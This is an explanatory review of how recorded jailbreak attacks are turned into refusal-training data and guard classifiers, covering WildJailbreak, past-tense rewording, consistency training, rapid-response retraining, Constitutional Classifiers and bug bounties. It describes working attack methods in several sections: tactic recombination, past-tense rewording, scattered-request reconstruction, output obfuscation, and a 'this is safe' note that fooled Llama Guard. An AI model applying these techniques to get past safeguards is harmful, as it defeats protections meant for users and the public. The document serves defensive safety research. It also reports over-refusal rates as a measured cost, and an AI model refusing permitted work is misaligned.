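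A low score on the old benchmark goals is weak evidence of safety, because developers have had years to train on them. Some newer benchmarks collect new attacks through prize competitions. Successful attacks have also become rare on some current models. In preliminary runs for *AI Security Leaderboard*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely worked, so the team checked its judge on a random sample of 100 replies from each model instead of a sample balanced between successes and failures.

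## 2024: expanding recorded attacks into refusal-training sets

A raw chat log makes a poor refusal-training set because a few popular jailbreaks recur thousands of times, the harmful requests reflect whatever users happened to want, and many recorded replies are what the developer wants to prevent. In 2024 researchers began extracting the techniques from recorded attacks and having language models apply them to new requests. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used this method in *WildTeaming at Scale* to build WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 prompts and replies.

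Jiang and colleagues also tested older public safety data. A small Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on general instructions with all refusals removed, complied with 59.1% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests. Adding the older data, which included Anthropic's 2022 data and the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected, raised the rate to 66.0%. Adding WildJailbreak instead cut it to 3.1%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the replies in the older data were the problem. The preferred reply in a comparison only has to be better than the other one, so it can still be a bad example to train on.

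### From chat logs to new attacks

The method, WildTeaming, breaks wrappers into parts called tactics. The story about the retired repairman, for instance, combines a fictional setting, an expert character and a demand for realistic detail.

1. **Collect attacks.** The team took one-message conversations from the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs in which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the message or the reply. It sent these messages to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,850 that produced harmful replies, as judged by Llama Guard.
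2. **Name the tactics.** Researchers read about 200 of the messages and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through every message, extracted the plain request and listed the tactics, including new ones, with a definition and a supporting excerpt for each. This gave about 105,000 tactics.
3. **Cluster them.** Software grouped tactics with similar definitions, because GPT-4 often gave the same trick different names. About 5,700 clusters remained.
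4. **Recombine them.** A language model received a new harmful request and two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and rewrote the request using them.
5. **Filter the results.** One classifier rejected rewrites that had drifted off topic, and another rejected those that were no longer harmful.
6. **Add replies.** Each surviving attack got the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version of the request.

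The logged attacks contained an average of 6.3 tactics each and forum jailbreaks 6.6, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's data. The logs yielded far more clusters than any other source, partly because the team mined 16,854 prompts from them and at most 1,400 from any other source.

The first step also limits what the method can find. OpenAI's classifier had missed most of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, and even with the replies checked, this step could miss a politely worded attack that gets a politely worded harmful answer. The method also finds no tactics that need several turns.

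The filters mainly save effort. In a test against Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 95.1% of goals with or without them, but the filters cut the average number of tries from 3.64 to 2.46.

Recombining tactics improves variety more than the basic success rate. To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 tries per goal, recorded how often it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five, and averaged the five rates. A method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%. WildTeaming scored 88.1% against Vicuna, while PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attack after seeing the target's replies, scored 59.5%. PAIR scored slightly higher on ordinary ASR by goal, 94.3% to 93.1%. A training set needs many different attacks on each goal, so the variety score is more relevant here.

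### Four kinds of example

WildJailbreak contains four types of request: each is either harmful or harmless, and either plain or wrapped. The examples below are based on the vending machine and do not come from the dataset.

| Kind | Number | Illustration | Reply to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | How to get drinks without paying | Refusal |
| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | How to get a refund from the machine | Answer |
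| Wrapped, harmful | 82,728 | The repairman explains how to rob it | Refusal |
| Wrapped, harmless | 78,706 | The repairman explains how to restock it | Answer |

The harmless examples are meant to limit over-refusal. The wrapped ones train the model not to refuse a request just because it involves role-play, and the plain ones do the same for alarming words. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and Mixtral (an open model) and GPT-4 added the wrappers. Users contributed only the tactics, so none of the prompts is a real user's message.

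### What happens when a component is missing

To test each component, the team trained versions of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 of each kind of WildJailbreak example. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of test prompts that succeeded.

| Safety data | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak's test attacks | ASR, forum jailbreaks | Wrapped harmless requests refused |
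|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Wrapped harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

Training on plain requests hardly helped against wrapped ones, and training on wrapped requests left the model fairly weak against plain ones. Leaving out the harmless examples made the model refuse more than half of the wrapped harmless requests. This over-refusal would be easy to miss on XSTest, where refusals of plain harmless requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%.

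The harmful-only model was also worse against forum jailbreaks than the model trained on all four kinds, even though it was better against WildJailbreak's own attacks. Without harmless examples in the same style, it may have learned to recognise the style of the generated prompts rather than the harm in them, and forum jailbreaks are written differently. The smaller amount of safety data may also have contributed.

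The 1.7% in the second row probably overstates how well the model resists attacks, because the test attacks came from the same process as the training attacks and share their tactics and writing style. The 14.0% on forum jailbreaks is a better guide to performance on text that people wrote. Even that test isn't fully independent, since popular forum jailbreaks also appear in the chat logs that supplied the tactics.

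Adding the full safety mix had little effect on the model's general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

To test the effect of data size, the team mixed increasing amounts of WildJailbreak into 150,000 general examples. Adding 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but raising the safety score above 95% took as many as 60,000, including both plain and wrapped examples. The score averages the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless requests answered, so even a model trained without safety data can score fairly high. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, that model resisted 29.0% of attacks and answered 99.2% of harmless requests, for a score of 64.1%.

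### What expansion adds and what it inherits

Expansion lets a developer choose the balance of the data. If users mostly asked for erotica, the developer can still apply their tactics to requests about weapons or fraud, and can produce a harmless counterpart for each one. This is also useful for training guard classifiers. But the result depends on which tactics the logs contained and which ones the mining step found. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated prompts don't fully resemble what users write and may reflect the style of the models that produced them.

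*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar trade-off for image generators. The team chose 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people wrote innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe images. The chosen prompts were split equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. The team sorted participants' descriptions of their own strategies into seven types, such as coded language, negation and changes of place. Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for each type, and software kept the four most dissimilar of each 20. This would have given 28,000 new prompts, but the models refused some requests, so the total was 27,650. Generating them took about 12 hours, while collecting the originals had taken months.

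The expanded set filled some gaps that the contest had left. For example, participants had used coded language for sexual and violent images but not for hate or stereotypes, and the models used it for all four. The prompts named 535 different places and national or religious groups, up from 58, partly because there were 28 times as many prompts and because one of the seven strategies was to change the place. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the names are spread, rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common names to about 179.

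The new prompts' effectiveness is less clear. The team used three automatic classifiers to count unsafe images.

| Classifier | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (nudity) | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Q16 (inappropriate images in general) | 18.4% | 11.7% |

Quaye and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable, but this is true only of the average, not of the individual classifiers. The comparison also puts the new prompts at a disadvantage, because contestants had chosen which of the original images to submit. The classifiers may also be measuring the wrong thing. Stable Diffusion's filter, which is designed to detect sexual content, flagged slightly more images from prompts about bias (40.7%) than from sexual prompts (39.6%).

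The team built this set to test image generators, not to train refusals, and withheld the new prompts to prevent misuse. It warns that if the human seeds lack variety, expansion may repeat or amplify the seeds' biases instead of finding new weaknesses. Refusal-training sets built from seeds have the same limitation.

Researchers still use WildJailbreak in 2026, often to test models. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses its harmful test prompts to measure attack success rate and its harmless ones to measure over-refusal. In *ASCENT* (2026), a sample of 200 harmful prompts had an average success rate of 43.1% against four models before further fine-tuning. Two automated attacks run separately against each model succeeded more often, at 53.8% and 59.1%, and two others succeeded less often.

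### A small change that defeated refusals

No expanded set covers every way of phrasing a harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested one of the simplest changes, which is to ask how people did something in the past instead of how to do it now. GPT-3.5 reworded each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, or goals, up to 20 times, and the attack on a goal counted as successful if any version worked. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by goal.

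| Model | Plain request | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, with a safety prompt | 0% | 27% | 9% |

Repeated tries explain only part of the increase, since a single rewording succeeded on 57% of goals with GPT-4o. The judges' estimates of the effect differ, but both are large for most models. Asking about the future also worked, though less well, succeeding on 61% of goals with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude. R2D2, a model trained to resist the automated attack from Zou and colleagues, failed on 98% of goals in the past tense, so training against one kind of attack had done little to protect it from another.

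Andriushchenko and Flammarion easily fixed the weakness to past-tense requests by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful goals, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They tested the model on another 50 goals. They also mixed different numbers of ordinary conversations into the training data to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

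| Refusals as a share of training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR by goal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The training data for every fine-tuned version contains the same number of refusals, so over-refusal depends on how much ordinary conversation is mixed in with them. The mix lacked harmless requests in the same form as the attacks, which WildJailbreak adds on purpose. Including innocent questions about history might have given a better trade-off, though the study didn't test this.

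The results show that the refusal training generalized to new goals, but they don't test new kinds of rewording, because GPT-3.5 reworded the training and test requests in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the original gap arose because refusal-training data contained too few past-tense requests. They point out that refusals generalize well between languages, perhaps because models represent the same idea similarly in each language but have to represent past and present differently. Developers therefore can't easily predict which changes in wording a model will need to see in training.

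### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

Consistency training, a more general approach, teaches a model to respond to a wrapped request as it already responds to the plain one. WildJailbreak similarly reuses the refusal of the plain request, but that refusal came from GPT-3.5. In consistency training, the model is trained on its own responses to plain requests, so its replies stay up to date when the developer's rules change.

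In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a method that other researchers had developed to stop models agreeing with users' mistakes and applied it to jailbreaks. They wrapped HarmBench requests in several kinds of jailbreak prompt, such as role-play or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to the wrapped request with its refusal of the plain one.

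The ASR for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% of prompts on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests to which the team added seen and unseen wrappers. The model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The team had left such requests out of training to compare methods in isolation, and expects that adding them would help. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its words answered more of these harmless requests (88.3%, compared with 75.5%) but stopped far fewer attacks, with an average ASR of 38.1% on two test sets, compared with 5.7%.

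Fresh replies showed little sign of improving refusals. Training on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes worked as well as training on the model's own, and it left the model significantly more willing to answer WildJailbreak's harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style prompts.

#### Learning from the model's own attempts

A fixed refusal shows the model one good reply, but gives no feedback on the replies it would actually write. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with two copies of the same model. The student sees the wrapped request and writes a reply. The teacher, which never changes, sees the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. The training signal for each token is:

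log(student's probability, given the wrapped request) − log(teacher's probability, given the plain request)

Suppose the student has an 80% chance of opening with "Sure" and the teacher has a 1% chance. The natural log of the student's probability minus that of the teacher's is 4.4, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student has a 10% chance of opening with an apology and the teacher has a 90% chance, the difference is −2.2, and training makes the apology more likely. "On-policy" means that the student writes new replies throughout training, so the feedback always applies to its current behaviour.

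The team used 100 HarmBench goals for training and another 100 for testing, each with one wrapped version per model. The table compares on-policy training with the older method, which uses fixed replies. The adaptive attacker was a language model trained separately against each defended model. It had 40 tries at each of 83 goals it hadn't trained on. Both ASR columns are calculated per goal. The last two columns show accuracy on science (GPQA) and mathematics (MATH-500) tests.

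| Model | Consistency training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacker | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% |
| | Fixed replies | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% |
| | Fixed replies | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% |
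| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| | Fixed replies | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% |

The two methods looked almost equal against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker revealed a difference between them on both Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b, attack success fell to zero with both methods, but the version trained on fixed replies was easy to defend because it could hardly answer anything. Its science score was far below chance.

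On-policy training preserved ability better, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on the science test and 22 on the mathematics test, which is more than "minimal degradation". Qwen3-4B kept its scores on both tests but fell from 84.3% to 68.4% on an instruction-following test. None of these tests includes harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, where over-refusal would be most likely.

The attacks were all machine-made and used role-play or an invented scenario. Most came from an existing collection generated with PAIR, and another language model wrote replacements for those that failed against the untrained models. The adaptive attacker also started from PAIR examples, so its near-zero success rate is good evidence of resistance to that style of attack, but much weaker evidence of resistance to past-tense requests, coded text or a person who persists over several turns. Recorded human attacks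 could add that variety. Consistency training needs plain and wrapped versions of the same request, and GPT-4 had already extracted the plain request from each logged attack for WildTeaming.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that training on jailbreak pairs with fixed replies also made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes. With suitable training pairs, the same method stopped attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply.

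Training a model to ignore the wrapper can also make it refuse too much. When the pupil asked for a scene with the repairman, the model wrote a harmless one, which was arguably better than refusing. Training it to match its refusal of the plain request would teach it to stop writing such scenes. Irpan and colleagues' selection rule would exclude this example if their judge recognised that the scene gave no real help. The rule also guards against the more basic risk that consistency training will teach a model to answer a wrapped harmful request because it already answers the plain one.

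## 2024 to 2026: bug bounties and classifiers updated after new attacks

Developers do refusal training before they release a model, but attackers keep inventing wrappers afterwards. Guard classifiers are quicker to update, so in 2024 researchers tested how well a developer can defend a model by retraining its classifier after each new attack. Anthropic adopted this approach in 2025 and also paid outsiders to find attacks.

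### Retraining a guard on one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a guard classifier improves with one example of a new attack. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find a successful attack by checking replies after users have received them. This check can be too slow or expensive to run in real time. The study assumes that it works.
2. Have a language model summarise the attack's strategy and write similar attacks for other goals. The team generated 1,000 variants per strategy.
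3. Fine-tune the guard, here Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks and an equal number of harmless messages from WildChat.
4. Reset the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

The team tested this on six automated attack strategies, including encoded requests and conversations that escalate over several turns. Each strategy also had an altered version, such as a different cipher, that was left out of the guard's training. The training and test attacks used different AdvBench goals. With one example of each strategy, the success rate per test attack fell by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged over three target models. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% on the original strategies and 3.2% on the altered ones.

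The variants contributed much of this. The average ASR across both tests was 12% when the team trained the guard on repeated copies of the same examples, and about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy. A rival defence, in which a language model wrote search patterns to match the attacks, also did well on the original strategies, but its effectiveness fell much more than the guard's on the altered ones.

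Refusals of harmless WildChat messages rose only slightly. However, the harmless training messages also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. Two filters had removed inappropriate messages from the data, so the test contained few harmless requests that resemble attacks.

The generated variants could also cause over-refusal, because many failed to preserve the harmful goal. One that was supposed to ask for a bomb instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency, but the guard still received it labelled as a jailbreak. WildTeaming filtered out rewrites that were no longer harmful, and the same step would help here.

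The altered attacks were also chosen in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the retrained guard. Even if the method works against live attackers, the first few attacks still succeed. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one reply could do serious damage.

Anthropic included rapid response to new attacks in its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three ways to find these attacks: a bug bounty, offline monitoring of conversations, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic planned to generate variants of each serious attack and retrain its classifiers within days or weeks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, while fixing a fundamental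 weakness may take weeks or months.

### Training data from written rules

The method behind those classifiers uses very little text from real attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of rules describing forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden categories include buying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones include school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team then creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.

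The team trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's output as it appears and can stop it partway. When testers find a weakness, the team can add a rule or a technique and regenerate the data without collecting more attacks by hand.

Human attackers contributed to the work in four ways.

| Contribution | Use | Training text? |
|---|---|---|
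| Known jailbreak techniques | Applied to the generated examples | Yes, as wrappers around synthetic requests |
| Descriptions of known techniques | Given to a model that wrote new attacks | Only the model's attacks, and only in the bug-bounty system |
| Attempts from the bug bounty | A test of the prototype, then a sample for comparing defences | Not among the listed training sources |
| Attacks found by Anthropic's own testers | Ingredients for an automated test | No, in the held-out part of the test |

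The model-written attacks, together with harmless questions added to balance them, generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Many of the attacks got a harmful-sounding reply that didn't answer the original question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer. It left both the attacks and the harmless questions out of its later chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy.

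To test the later classifiers, Sharma and colleagues chose ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons. They built attacks for these questions by combining ingredients from published jailbreaks, their own red teaming, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any attack that couldn't get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The held-out test consisted of the 5,681 remaining attacks that used ingredients absent from the training data. These included entirely new jailbreaks and attacks that specifically targeted systems with classifiers.

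Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the held-out attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the corresponding attack success rates as 86% and 4.4%.

This is a much stricter test than a random split because it holds out whole techniques, but the attacks cover only ten questions. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms, and that dataset may have included the held-out attacks. The techniques were new to the input classifier, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the replies may have resembled those in the output classifier's training data.

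The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. However, they wrongly flagged 26% of the difficult chemistry questions in the GPQA science test, compared with 1.5% of the chemistry questions in an easier exam. Without the examples generated from the permitted categories, the team had to set looser thresholds to avoid blocking harmless messages, which made the classifiers much less robust.

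### What a bug bounty collects

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. For its bounty on an earlier prototype of the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the bounty, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's figure of over 3,000 hours is based on this estimate.

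The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that an unrestricted model usually gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unrestricted model's average. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

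None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unrestricted model gives, the best report answered five questions and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it was far from usable.

Many of the reported successes would have made bad training data. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader, either by replacing a harmful question with a harmless one that used similar words or by producing very long answers that happened to match the checklist. In the vending-machine example, the pupil might ask how locks on metal cabinets work and get an answer that shared many words with instructions for robbing the machine. A classifier trained to block that exchange would learn to block questions about locks.

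Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the programme's recorded queries against several systems, which showed how often the original goal had been lost. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) per query.

| System | ASR |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

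Even a model that refuses nothing gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about one in six queries. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Labeling a bounty log by its assigned questions, without checking what each message requests, will mark many fairly innocent messages as attacks.

Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the total number of participants, so the two accounts differ on how many people failed the first question. Of the four winning entries, HackerOne says one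 used a universal jailbreak, one was a borderline case, and two used different jailbreaks for different questions. Only the first clearly met the challenge's main aim, although a count of questions answered would show all four as complete successes.

The recorded answers may also understate what the attacks could do. On seven of the eight questions, the average winning answer scored lower than the unrestricted model's, and it was often barely above the pass mark. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed. Paying participants for passing therefore produces many attacks that only just pass.

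A later programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then raised the maximum to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, which improved the submissions. These changes suit a search for universal jailbreaks, but they give people less reason to report narrow attacks, which could still help retrain a classifier.

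### Two attacks that led to a redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The output classifier then receives text that can be impossible to interpret without the user's message.

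Disguises like these can also make the model less capable. In tests of two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

The team responded with an exchange classifier, which checks each output together with its input. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it, and a request split into pieces often becomes obvious once the model starts reassembling it.

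The team compared the designs in further bug bounties. A "high-risk" finding is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk findings | Red-teaming queries | Findings per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.038% |
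| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the older design, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and findings were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries. A split at least that favourable to them would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the questions and payments changed between programmes, and the systems guarded different models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

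Participants also took longer to find an attack on the exchange classifier. They found four jailbreaks that got the older system to give passing answers to all eight questions, and estimated that these took 27 hours on average. They found only one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run, which led to the two-stage system. A classifier that needs less computation screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier for the final decision. The team set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of recorded attacks from internal red teaming. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. This is a sensible use of old attacks because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. A new attack unlike the recorded ones could still fail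 to trigger the first classifier, so the more accurate one would never check it.

No single jailbreak from the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty's 569,000 queries did not produce one, so a bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

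The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. When it escalates an exchange to the second classifier, it combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the older design in 2025, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage system refused fewer messages than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the two-stage system's compute. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

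The team also used recorded human attacks as a test set, with about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used in training. This split by person implies that some real attacks, from other red teamers, were used as training text by then. The team reused the test set to choose the weights for combining the classifiers, which makes the combined scores slightly optimistic, though equal weights worked almost as well.

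### Whether to train on an attack or redesign around it

Adding training examples can't stop some attacks. Suppose the pupil tells the homework helper to call the vending machine a piano and each can a note. The reply reads like a music lesson. An output classifier that receives only the reply has to give it the same score as a real music lesson, so labelling it as an attack trains the classifier to block music lessons. If the classifier also receives the pupil's message, its inputs differ in the two cases.

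Results with exchange classifiers support this argument. Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier already worked well as an exchange classifier, so they used it without special training. The improvement therefore didn't require training on the new attacks. Some of it may have come from model size, because the new classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced.

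Human attackers also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One bounty report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Training on the report would not have fixed that error. Peng and colleagues found that one of their attacks got past Llama Guard once each message included a note saying it was safe. Llama Guard was a language model that could follow instructions in the text it was judging. More training examples might teach it to ignore such notes, but a developer would also want to know whether other instructions work.

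Retraining is more useful when the classifier already receives enough information to recognise the attack. An unfamiliar cipher or role-play is visible in the user's message, and the rapid-response results suggest that training on many variants of a single example can block many similar attacks. Retraining is also much faster than a redesign. But training on variants of one attack may not protect against the same trick in another setting. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a main model on successful red-team attacks and found that the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. They trained the model to refuse rather than training a classifier, so their finding doesn't contradict the rapid-response results.

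No study here tested both remedies on the same system against the same attack, so their benefits can't be compared directly. On this evidence, recorded attacks have been most useful for revealing design faults, while retraining is a good way to limit the damage until those faults are fixed. A developer can first check whether the guard has the information needed to distinguish the attack from a harmless exchange. If it doesn't, adding the attack to the training set will mostly cause false alarms.

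Developers need a more complete record to find a design fault in a defence than to retrain an input classifier. To find the fault, they need the whole conversation, each classifier's score and the point at which the reply should have stopped. Anthropic's bounty required participants to submit message IDs, which let the company retrieve the original inputs and outputs and grade them again.

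## 2025 to 2026: testing attack classifiers on collections they were not trained on

Developers often test a guard classifier on records from the same collections that supplied its training data, and scores above 99% are common. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers instead tested classifiers on collections not used in training, and the scores usually fell. Such a fall is hard to explain. The classifier may have memorised its training attacks, or learned to recognise a collection rather than an attack. The new collection may also be harder, or use a different definition of an attack.

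### Contamination and shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a classifier relies on something that correlates with the label in its training data but has nothing to do with what makes a message an attack. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require an overlap between the test and training material.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 benign emails and 1,000 role-play attacks. The rule "flag anything that isn't an email" classifies all 2,000 correctly. It also correctly classifies new emails and role-plays from the same sources, even if none of them repeat text from the training set. The developer then tries 100 messages of each of these four kinds.

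| Message | Correct verdict | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | Pass | Pass |
| Email with a hidden instruction to forward private files | Flag | Pass |
| Role-play in which a repairman explains how to rob a vending machine | Flag | Flag |
| Role-play in which he explains how to restock it | Pass | Flag |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Contamination and shortcuts can be found with different tests. To check for contamination, the developer can remove test records that have near-copies in the training data. If the score falls, contamination was inflating it. Fresh records from the same source also reveal memorisation, but a classifier that uses a shortcut will still do well on them. To find the shortcut, the developer has to break the link between format and label, as in the table. Testing on a new collection can reveal either problem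 but doesn't show which one lowered the score.

### Holding out one collection at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the choice of test matters. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets, which total about 105,000 messages, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" covers plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out. Six of these contain only attacks, five only benign messages and six both.

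The main classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations using learned weights. Fomin first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the pooled messages into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The stricter method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, tests the probe on each of the 17 datasets after training it on the other 16.

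The table shows the results for probes on four models. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random benign message.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

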